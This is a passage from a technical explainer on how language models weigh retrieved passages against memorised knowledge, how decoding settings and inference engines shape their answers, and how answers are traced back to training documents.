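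Lai and Huang traced the problem to the part of the prompt that gives the passage priority. On 902 questions about later events, telling models to put the passage first, with no check, raised the number of false answers. Adding the check lowered it again in all five models they tested. For the earlier events, a prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers that the "check" prompt had displaced. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. A weakness of the study is that the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the passages and graded the answers, though a second grader agreed with it on 92% of a sample.

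A single answer is also a rough measure of what a model knows. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 100 answers to each question, using 20 different wordings, and sorted the results into five groups. A model could be consistently right, consistently wrong, divided between answers that included the right one, divided between wrong answers, or without any real preference. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, can miss such differences. It is about the same for a model that gives three answers 45%, 45% and 10% of the time as for one that gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, although only the second gives one answer much more often than the others.

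When Xiao and colleagues supplied passages that supported the right answer, all nine models became consistently right more often, and the gaps between them narrowed. They also examined which features of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the question, were associated with a successful correction. These features were much the same for models that were divided or partly right, but different for models that were consistently wrong. A passage that fills a gap in a model's memory may therefore fail to correct a firmly memorized error.

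### When the training corpus is known

For most models, researchers can only guess whether a failure to answer means the fact was missing from the training text. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus of 97 million mostly educational web pages is public. For about 14,000 questions from two standard test sets, they searched the corpus for pages containing the answer and had a language model discard accidental matches. They found answers to 66% of the questions in one set and 71% in the other. Of the remaining questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model answered only about 1% correctly when given no passage, which suggests the search missed little.

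The table shows results for a 2.2-billion-parameter model on the second set of questions, SQuAD, which includes its own Wikipedia passages. The strict score requires the expected wording, while the lenient score is assigned by a language model that accepts other wordings.

| Answer in the corpus? | Passage supplied | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Yes | An extract from the corpus | 51.2% | 58.7% |
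| Yes | The test's own passage | 72.1% | 77.9% |
| No | The test's own passage | 61.0% | 73.7% |

The passage made by far the biggest difference, even when it came from a page already in the training corpus. With the same kind of passage, the model also did better on questions whose answers were in the corpus. This gap was 11 points on the strict score but only 4 on the lenient one, so memory may help partly by leading the model to phrase the answer as the test expects. The two groups also contain different questions, and those whose answers appear nowhere in 97 million pages may be harder. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the relevant pages, as O'Brien and colleagues did for one area of biology.

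How often a fact appears in the corpus also matters less when the model is given a passage. Without one, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 corpus pages as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer. With a passage, accuracy still rose with frequency, but much less steeply on SQuAD.

Irrelevant passages lowered the model's scores even when it had seen the answer in training. On the first set of questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% with no passage and 19.4% with an irrelevant one. It scored 49.2% with only the passage that contained the answer, but 37.8% when four irrelevant passages separated that passage from the question.

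### Reasoning about familiar and invented facts

Memory can also affect how well a model reasons about a text that contains everything it needs. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions about each. It also includes ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept events in order and made sure numbers added up to their totals, so each version was consistent. A model that relied only on the text should do equally well on the real and invented versions.

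All nine models were less accurate when the names and numbers were invented. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the new names and numbers. Across all questions, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

The models rarely erred by ignoring the text and recalling the real facts. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the answer for the real article. The paper does not establish the cause of the gap. Familiar names may make a text easier to follow, or the models may have trouble keeping track of unusual invented ones. More reasoning did not close the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance.

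Tighidet and colleagues also tested articles in which they replaced only some of the names and numbers with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half were replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. A half-changed article makes false statements about people and places the model still recognises, so it conflicts with the model's memory as well as containing unfamiliar names. Real web pages with errors also mix true and false details, though the errors are usually fewer.

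### The order and names of sources

When the context holds several sources, their order can affect which ones a model uses. Chen and Koudas tested this with search switched off, so that the evidence stayed fixed. They gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order until every source had appeared in every position. GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind their ChatGPT data, cited the first source in 60% of answers and the last in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's citation rate was between 57% and 59% for every position.

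In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that seven models favoured earlier evidence when the supplied passages contradicted one another. But the nanochat model did best when the passage with the answer came last, right before the question, so developers cannot assume that one order suits every model.

Brand names also affect which products a model recommends. Chen and Koudas wrote profiles of equal length for products from 19 companies, using facts from the companies' own websites, and asked the models to choose the best three of five. They hid the brand names in some prompts and showed them in others, without changing the facts. Showing the brand names changed the products' chances of reaching the top three by 2.1 times the normal variation between repeats of the same prompt for ChatGPT's model, and by 3.3 times for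 Gemini's. The names of publishers that had written about the products had less effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times.

In ChatGPT's model, the American cable company Spectrum reached the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was visible, while Google Fiber gained 12 points. The researchers also assigned names to profiles at random and told the model that the names carried no information. One profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Nothing in these prompts contradicts what the model learned in training. Its memory of a brand seems to change how it weighs the facts in the prompt, even when it is told that the name carries no information.

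These were small models, and hiding the names did not work perfectly. ChatGPT's model identified well-known internet providers from their facts alone 26% to 33% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing. If anything, this would make the measured effect of showing the names too small.

In the answers that Chen and Koudas collected with search on, cited pages mattered more when the model had learned less about the subject in training. When ChatGPT cited an independent page that named a business-software vendor, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were about 40 times higher. For home-internet companies, which its model had learned much more about, the odds were only about 4 times higher. This is a correlation, but it fits Lai and Huang's finding that passages influence a model's answers more when they concern events missing from its training data.

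### Should a model follow the page or resist it?

One view is that a model should follow the context, because facts change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model with older training data needs to follow a page that reports Spain's win. The same applies to a company's internal documents, which were probably not in the model's training data. Some methods are built on this view. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that context-aware decoding assumes the context is more reliable than memory.

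The other view is that a model should not follow retrieved text when it has good reason not to, because pages can be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) recalls the search engine that in 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. The first answer accurately repeated a joke from a forum thread the engine had retrieved, and the second accurately repeated a satirical article.

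Tests also differ in what they count as correct. Some give a model credit for following the supplied passage even when the passage is false, while FutureBench gives credit only for the true answer. The same change to a model could therefore raise its score on one of those tests and lower its score on FutureBench.

Pham Van and Tran argue that neither view can be right everywhere. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Suppose a share f of the passages is right. If the system applies the same rule whatever f is, and if f is the only thing that differs between one use and another, its average score is

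$$S(f) = f\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-f)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right are its scores with right and wrong passages. This is a straight line in f.

They tested 13 methods on questions whose supporting facts they could swap for false ones. With a Qwen3.5 model, the methods that mostly followed the context scored 64 to 72 (after multiplying by 100) when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Without any context, the model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly, which gives a score of about −1 however reliable the passages are. If f is the fraction of passages that are right, and we take the middle of each range, a method that follows the context scores 68f − 65.5(1 − f), which is higher than −1 when f is above about 0.48. So on these questions, following the context was better than ignoring it if at least half the passages were right.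 The threshold would be higher for a model that knew more of the answers.

A search tool for a company's checked manuals should therefore treat conflicts differently from one that reads forum posts. A model can't tell from a single question what share of passages is reliable. Pham Van and Tran built a system that lets its operator specify this share. Before answering, the model writes down what it knows about the facts in the context, and a small trained program estimates how reliable each note is. When the specified share was correct, the system beat the best other method at every mixture of right and wrong contexts, by up to 26 points. In practice, an operator could only estimate the share, and the system gave no advantage when the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

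The notes themselves made a large difference. Pham Van and Tran gave the Qwen model false information about questions it could answer without any context. It got only 8.2% of them right with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, and 67.0% with the notes. The model had evidently kept the memorized answers but, under the ordinary prompt, seldom used them when given false information.

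### What training for either side costs

Developers can also train a model to resist false passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes one such method, Knowledgeable-R1. Ordinary reinforcement learning with passages has the model answer with the passage in its context and rewards correct answers. If the passage is false, the model may rarely give the answer it memorized, so training has little chance to reward that answer. Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model answer without the passage. It then puts the passage back into the context and makes the model more likely to give that answer if it earns a higher reward than the other answers.

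The table gives average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over three sets of questions with right passages and three with wrong ones.

| Method | Right passages | Wrong passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passage shown | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Untrained, passage shown | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

The method scored almost 13 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning when passages were wrong and about 1 point lower when they were right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gain was 8 points and the loss was 2. The loss was larger when the model had to rely on the passage. In one group of questions where the Qwen model did not know the answer and the passage was right, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.1%. Where the model knew the answer and the passage was wrong, accuracy rose from 46.5% to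 79.6%. Some of the overall gain probably doesn't come from resisting wrong passages, because the trained model did better with wrong passages than the untrained one did with no passage. Training may also have made it better at this kind of question.

In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) found another drawback, which appears when retrieved passages contradict one another. They trained the same Llama model with several methods and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, Knowledgeable-R1 gained 7.5 points on conflicts between a passage and memory but lost 6.7 on conflicts between passages. Trustworthy-Alignment, which trains a model to answer from its context, gained 2.6 points on conflicts between passages and lost 1.0 on conflicts with memory. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lost almost 5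 points on both.

A model trained on the two kinds of conflict one after the other still did better on whichever kind came last. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 70.8 on conflicts between passages and 77.3 on conflicts with memory when the memory conflicts came second. In the opposite order, it scored 79.7 and 69.2. Ma and colleagues' method, ReCon, instead mixes the two kinds and tracks how strongly each is changing the model. When one kind falls behind, ReCon gives the model more attempts at questions of that kind that it recently failed. With ReCon, the same Qwen model scored 82.0 and 83.0, so the trade-off between the two kinds of conflict comes at least partly from how developers train the model.

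## How decoding turns probabilities into one particular answer

Training, instructions and retrieved passages all affect a reply by changing the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Decoding turns those scores into a choice of token. Developers can change the decoding rule without changing the weights or the context, so two products built on the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

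### Temperature and truncation

Suppose someone asks who founded information theory, and the model gives "Shannon" a score of 2, "Wiener" 1 and "Turing" 0. (The scores are invented, each name counts as one token, and every other token is too unlikely to matter.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "Shannon" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%.

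| Temperature | Shannon | Wiener | Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Temperature changes the gaps between the names' probabilities but never their order. Halving it has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, which concentrates probability on the likelier names. Post-training can similarly narrow a model's answers before decoding starts. As the temperature approaches 0, the top name's probability approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

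With three names, even the least likely one is a sensible guess. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most of them make no sense at any given point. If the nonsensical tokens together had 1% of the probability at each step, random sampling would pick at least one of them in about 95% of 300-token replies (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Truncation rules therefore remove unlikely tokens before each draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

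*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) describes the common rules for limiting which tokens can be sampled. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p compares each token with the most probable one and drops those that fall below a set fraction of its probability.

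In the example at temperature 1, top-k with k set to 2 keeps only Shannon and Wiener, whose probabilities become 73% and 27%. Top-p at 0.9 gives the same result because Shannon alone has less than 90% and adding Wiener brings the total to 91%. Min-p at 0.05 keeps any name with at least 5% of Shannon's 67% probability, or about 3%, so Turing stays in. At 0.2 the threshold rises to 13% and Turing drops out.

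The order of these steps also matters. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, Shannon and Wiener together have only 81%, so top-p at 0.9 keeps all three names. If it applies top-p first, it removes Turing before the temperature flattens the rest, leaving Shannon at 62% and Wiener at 38%. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, truncates before applying temperature by default. In La Rosa's tests at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

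Default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa lists 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

### The best next token and the best answer

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but the result is not always the most probable answer. Suppose a model has to name the author of an obscure novel. It gives "John" a probability of 55% and "Mary" 45%. After "John", it gives "Smith" 40%, "Jones" 30% and "Brown" 30%. After "Mary", it gives "Lee" 90% and "Hall" 10%. Greedy decoding writes "John Smith", which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.40, or 22%, although "Mary Lee" has a probability of 0.45 × 0.90, or 40.5%.

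Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers at once. With two beams, it keeps both "John" and "Mary" after the first step, multiplies in the probabilities of the next tokens, and ends up with "Mary Lee". Beam search is common in machine translation, but chatbots seldom use it because it needs more computation and tends to make open-ended writing dull and repetitive.

A lower temperature can also favour the wrong author. At a temperature of 0.5, applied to each token in turn, the chance of "John Smith" rises from 22% to 28% and that of "Mary Lee" falls from 40.5% to 39.6%. If the software could apply the same temperature to whole answers, "Mary Lee" would rise to 61%. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that the two methods give similar results only when the candidate tokens hardly differ in what can follow them.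 In this example they differ a lot, because "John" has three plausible surnames and "Mary" has essentially one.

### How an early token commits the rest

Each token in a reply becomes part of the context for the ones after it. The model can write a correction later, but ordinary decoding never changes an earlier token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reports asking a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens of every reply were the same, up to the point where the text names Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Further splits brought the total to 80 different replies. Temperature 0 should have made every reply identical, but rounding caused them to differ. Both birthplaces are correct, but a wrong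 one would have entered the text in the same way, and the model would have written the next sentences to fit it.

Much of the randomness in a reply can come from a few uncertain tokens. In *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure how far the tokens drawn deviate from the model's predictions over a whole reply. They prove that the expected square of this deviation equals the expected sum of 1 − p over the tokens drawn, where p is each token's probability. If a reply has 100 tokens with probability 0.99 and five with probability 0.40, the sum is 4, and the five uncertain tokens contribute 3.

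Reasoning models write a long passage, which products often hide or summarise, before the visible answer. The software draws those tokens one at a time too, and the answer then depends on them. If x is the context, r the reasoning and y the answer,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reasoning settles on Shannon in 70% of runs and on Wiener in 30%, and that the answer repeats the reasoning's choice 99% of the time. Over many runs, about 70% of the answers will be Shannon. Within any one run, however, the name the model writes will nearly always have a probability of 0.99. Using greedy decoding for the answer alone would change almost nothing, because the reasoning has already settled on a name. A high probability on the final name shows that the name follows from the reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether another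 run would produce the same name.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning off before measuring the probabilities that models give to different digits, because a reasoning passage may already determine the digit before the model answers.

### What the settings do to accuracy

La Rosa tested 13 models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions with ten options. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10.

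Across the six models, the share of replies that ended in a wrong answer stayed flat or fell, while the share that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. La Rosa had another model read a sample of the replies that hit the limit. For Llama 3.1 8B, all the sampled replies from temperature 1.3 had broken down into incoherent text, while all those from 0.7 were coherent but unfinished. One would expect this if a few very unlikely tokens derail a long text.

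The effect of truncation fits that explanation, because truncation removes the tail. At temperature 1.3, the best truncation rule for each fragile model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation could restore little on models that had kept their accuracy. The largest gain at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 was 3.3 points, but the test was too small to rule out a true gain of up to 9 points. Each task had only 50 questions, the multiple-choice questions were all about business, and the models ran without extended reasoning.

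Post-training affects how much a model's score drops at a high temperature. Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 8B come from the same pretrained model, but Hermes 3 lost 19 points while Llama lost 38.

The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If one attempt succeeds with probability u, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − u)^k. For example, a model might solve an easy problem 95% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time at a low temperature, but 70% and 20% of the time at a higher one (invented numbers). The low temperature then has a slightly higher average success rate with one attempt per problem (48% against 45%), but a much lower one with ten (55% against 95%).

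Papagiannis and colleagues treat choosing the temperature as balancing two limits, one that keeps answers varied and one that keeps them plausible. They prove that if the required variety grows with the number of attempts in a certain way, the best temperature generally rises too. A test on programming problems showed the same trend. This matters for systems that can check several candidate programs and keep one that works.

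### Asking a model to choose at random

A chatbot can fail to pick numbers evenly even though its software draws tokens at random. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, in 1,024 separate conversations. Models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families all failed, and statistical tests showed that a fair draw would have almost no chance of producing such uneven results. The models picked some numbers too often, including 7 and, for larger ranges, 42. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 gave 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

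The random draw works properly, but it uses the model's own probabilities instead of the ones in the request. With reasoning off, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.39% and the digit 1 only 0.02%. Its pretrained base model was much closer to even, giving each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, so post-training probably caused much of the imbalance.

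Gu and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time, and no setting fixed the problem. Raising the temperature is a weak remedy when one answer is far more likely than another. In the Olmo model, 3 is about 3,500 times as likely as 1, and a temperature of 2 reduces that ratio only to its square root, about 59. With other models, the researchers raised the temperature as high as 10, but the results still failed the tests and the replies increasingly broke the requested format.

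Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security guard choosing which of four servers to inspect, and to give each an equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who noticed the pattern could target D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the guard chose evenly.

The models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and take the fifth colour. With these numbers, Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for choosing each option equally often. Letting Gemini models run code helped only if the code used a fresh starting value each time. Otherwise, the software that ran it returned the same "random" results in every conversation.

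### Facts that sampling cannot reach

A random draw can produce an answer that greedy decoding would miss, but only if the model gives that answer a reasonable probability. If the right name has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of producing it. Top-k, top-p or min-p sampling would usually cut that chance to zero.

A higher temperature raises the probability of the right name along with those of many wrong ones. Take a wrong name with a score of 10 and 1,000 other names with a score of 0, one of which is right:

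| Temperature | Leading wrong name | Right name | The other 999 wrong names together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.004% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 0.09% | 87.0% |

The right name becomes 20 times as likely but still appears in fewer than one in 1,000 answers. When it does appear, nothing in the random draw distinguishes that answer from the others.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested how often repeated sampling produces a correct answer. They gave three models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

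Some of those failures occurred even though the model's weights held the information needed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was right, then added the correct answer to the list of candidates. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so this is a looser standard of knowledge than a correct reply. The classifier's measure of knowledge exceeded the best measure based on output probabilities by an average of 57% for Gemma, but only 14% for Llama.

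Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers, which gave a 12% relative improvement over greedy decoding. They estimate that a further 40% gain would have been possible if the missing correct answers had been sampled. Giving the model a passage that states the fact can help even when drawing more samples would not, because the passage changes the probabilities.

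### Amplifying the effect of a passage

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an early LLaMA model that was given text saying Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two".

Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the passage at every step and combines the two scores for each token:

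$$z = (1+a)\, z_{\text{with}} - a\, z_{\text{without}}$$

When a = 0, this is ordinary decoding. A larger a gives more weight to whatever the passage changed. The table shows the calculation for the World Cup question, using invented scores and a = 1.

| | Score without the passage | Score with the passage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 5 | 3 | 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 |
| "Three" | 1 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 |

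Ordinary decoding at temperature 1 would give "Two" 62% of the probability shared by these two answers, while the combined scores give "Three" 95%. The passage had already raised "Three" and lowered "Two", but not enough to put "Three" ahead. The formula amplifies that change, and in this example any a above 1/7 makes "Three" the more likely answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions for which earlier researchers had replaced the answer in each passage with a different one and counted the replacement as correct. With a set to 1, the score of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, gained much less, from 73.0% to 77.1% in its largest version. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that the method doubles the computation because it needs two passes through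 the model for each token.

The formula amplifies a passage's effect whether the passage is true or false. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. Without a passage, it gives "Paris" a score of 6 and "Lyon" a score of 1. After reading a passage that says the capital is Lyon, it gives them 3 and 3.5. Ordinary decoding then gives "Lyon" a probability of 62%. Context-aware decoding with a set to 1 produces combined scores of 0 for "Paris" and 6 for "Lyon", which raises the probability of "Lyon" to 99.8%. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* tested this question on four models. All of them answered "Paris" without the passage and "Lyon" with it, under both ordinary and context-aware decoding.

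The same paper compared decoding rules on facts sorted by whether each model had already learned them. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer. The last row is the paper's own method. It amplifies the passage's influence only when the passage raises the model's confidence in its top token, and otherwise shifts back towards what the model learned in training.

| Decoding rule | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
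|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Context-aware, a = 1 | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Adaptive | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

With false passages, context-aware decoding scored under 1% on all four models. Greedy decoding scored only 1% to 5%, so amplification could not lower the score much further. It lowered the score far more when the passage was correct. The formula exaggerates the choice between stopping and continuing, as well as the choice between two answers. Llama 3 tended to copy whole sentences from the passage, which the strict scoring counted as wrong even if they contained the answer. Qwen2.5 stopped too soon, giving "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming, and Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores.

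Shi and colleagues had found the opposite with unaltered passages, where context-aware decoding raised LLaMA's score from 23.8% to 34.0%. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is uncertain why they disagree. Perhaps the newer models already follow passages closely under greedy decoding, so a fixed extra push mostly distorts their text. The adaptive method is safer, but it still gave the wrong answer to at least two-thirds of the questions with false passages. It also needs the model's full probabilities, which services that return only text do not provide.

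### Forcing an answer into a format

Programs that use a chatbot's output often need it in a fixed format, such as a list of labelled fields. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others, as truncation does. If the format allowed only "Wiener" or "Turing", Wiener would get 73% and Turing 27%, no matter how probable Shannon was before.

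Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking tokens that would break a required format cannot make the right answer less likely, as long as the format allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The blocked tokens' probability shifts to the tokens that remain. Earlier researchers had found that forced formats made models reason worse. In tests on 11 models, Nguyen and colleagues traced most of that loss to differences in the prompts and requested formats, such as making the model reason inside a data field. When the prompts and formats matched, constrained decoding did as well as free decoding or better.

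### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Decoding at temperature 0 involves no random draw, so the same context ought to give the same reply every time. The 1,000 replies about Feynman differed because computers round their sums. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Language models compute each score by adding up huge numbers of products, and the order of the additions changes the last digits in the same way.

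The order in which the software adds numbers can depend on how busy the service is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the software splits up the sums. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab argues that changing load, and therefore changing batch size, is the main cause of the variation. A common earlier explanation was that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

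The rounding usually doesn't change the words. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply depends on which token is chosen. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines involved with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, have since built a deterministic mode based on that work.

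Differences between programs can be much larger. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same five models through six inference engines, the programs that compute a model's output. They used the same prompts and hardware, set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The two engines gave different final answers to 27% of the questions. For the three Qwen3 models, the engines' scores on the same test differed by less than half a point.

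Most of the large gap came from hidden defaults in Ollama. It inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing that token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The penalty probably did so much harm because a mathematical argument has to repeat the same numbers and symbols.

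Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected such settings. Some engines store the computations for the start of a prompt and reuse them, which changes the order of additions. When two tokens have equal scores, the reference engine takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while an engine called LMDeploy takes whichever one a parallel process happens to return. Changes like these raised or lowered scores on a set of 198 science questions by up to 3.5 points. Reasoning models usually departed from the reference text earlier than other models.

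Most of these engines gave the same score on all 12 repeats of a test. Someone who repeated a question on one engine could therefore get the same answer every time, yet get a different answer from the same weights on another engine. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also found differences between engines at temperature 0, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The Gemma model's results barely changed, while those of the Llama and Qwen models changed more. With each engine at its default settings, they attribute roughly 39% of the variability in scores to the engine and the rest to random draws and differing defaults.

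Many services let programmers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws at temperatures above 0. The seed does not fix the batch size, the engine or the engine's hidden defaults. Pape and colleagues ask providers to return an identifier for the software behind each reply, so that users can at least tell when that software has changed.

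## Tracing an answer to training documents

A model's weights don't record where it learned a fact such as Claude Shannon's birthplace, but someone with the training corpus can look for the source. They can search the corpus for text that matches the answer, or they can use training-data attribution, which estimates which training documents caused the model to give that answer.

### Matching the text

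*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching tool that the Allen Institute for AI runs for its own open models. The tool searches all the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from web pages to post-training examples. Searching these 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for matches to an answer of average length takes about four and a half seconds.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of "born in Petoskey" sit next to one another. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 halvings.

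OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. For each token in the answer, it finds the longest run of text starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. It never extends a match past the end of a sentence, and it drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the matches made of rarer words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
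3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with the word-matching formula BM25, taking the user's question and the answer together as the query.

The first step needs only one lookup per token. Suppose the rest of the answer is "Petoskey, Michigan, to a judge and a teacher" and no document contains that whole phrase. The search still finds where the phrase would be in the sorted list, perhaps between "Petoskey, Michigan, to a family" and "Petoskey, Michigan, to attend". One of those two neighbours must have the longest opening in common with the phrase, so the match is "Petoskey, Michigan, to a".

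For the second step, the tool multiplies together how common each token is in the corpus. If each word of "it was one of the" makes up 1% of the corpus, the product is 10⁻¹⁰. "Petoskey, Michigan" is shorter, but its product might be near 10⁻¹⁴ because the names are rare, so the tool would keep it first. (These frequencies are invented.)

A match proves only that the words occur in the training data and that the model could have learned them there. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool returned ten documents with those words, which is the most it ever shows. If the corpus holds many more, the model would probably have written the same sentence even if those ten had been left out of its training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A matching document may also be wrong or use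 the words in another context.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that when the tool merges overlapping matches, the highlighted passage may occur nowhere in the corpus. If one page has "born in Petoskey, Michigan" and another has "Michigan, in 1916", the tool could highlight "born in Petoskey, Michigan, in 1916" as a single match.

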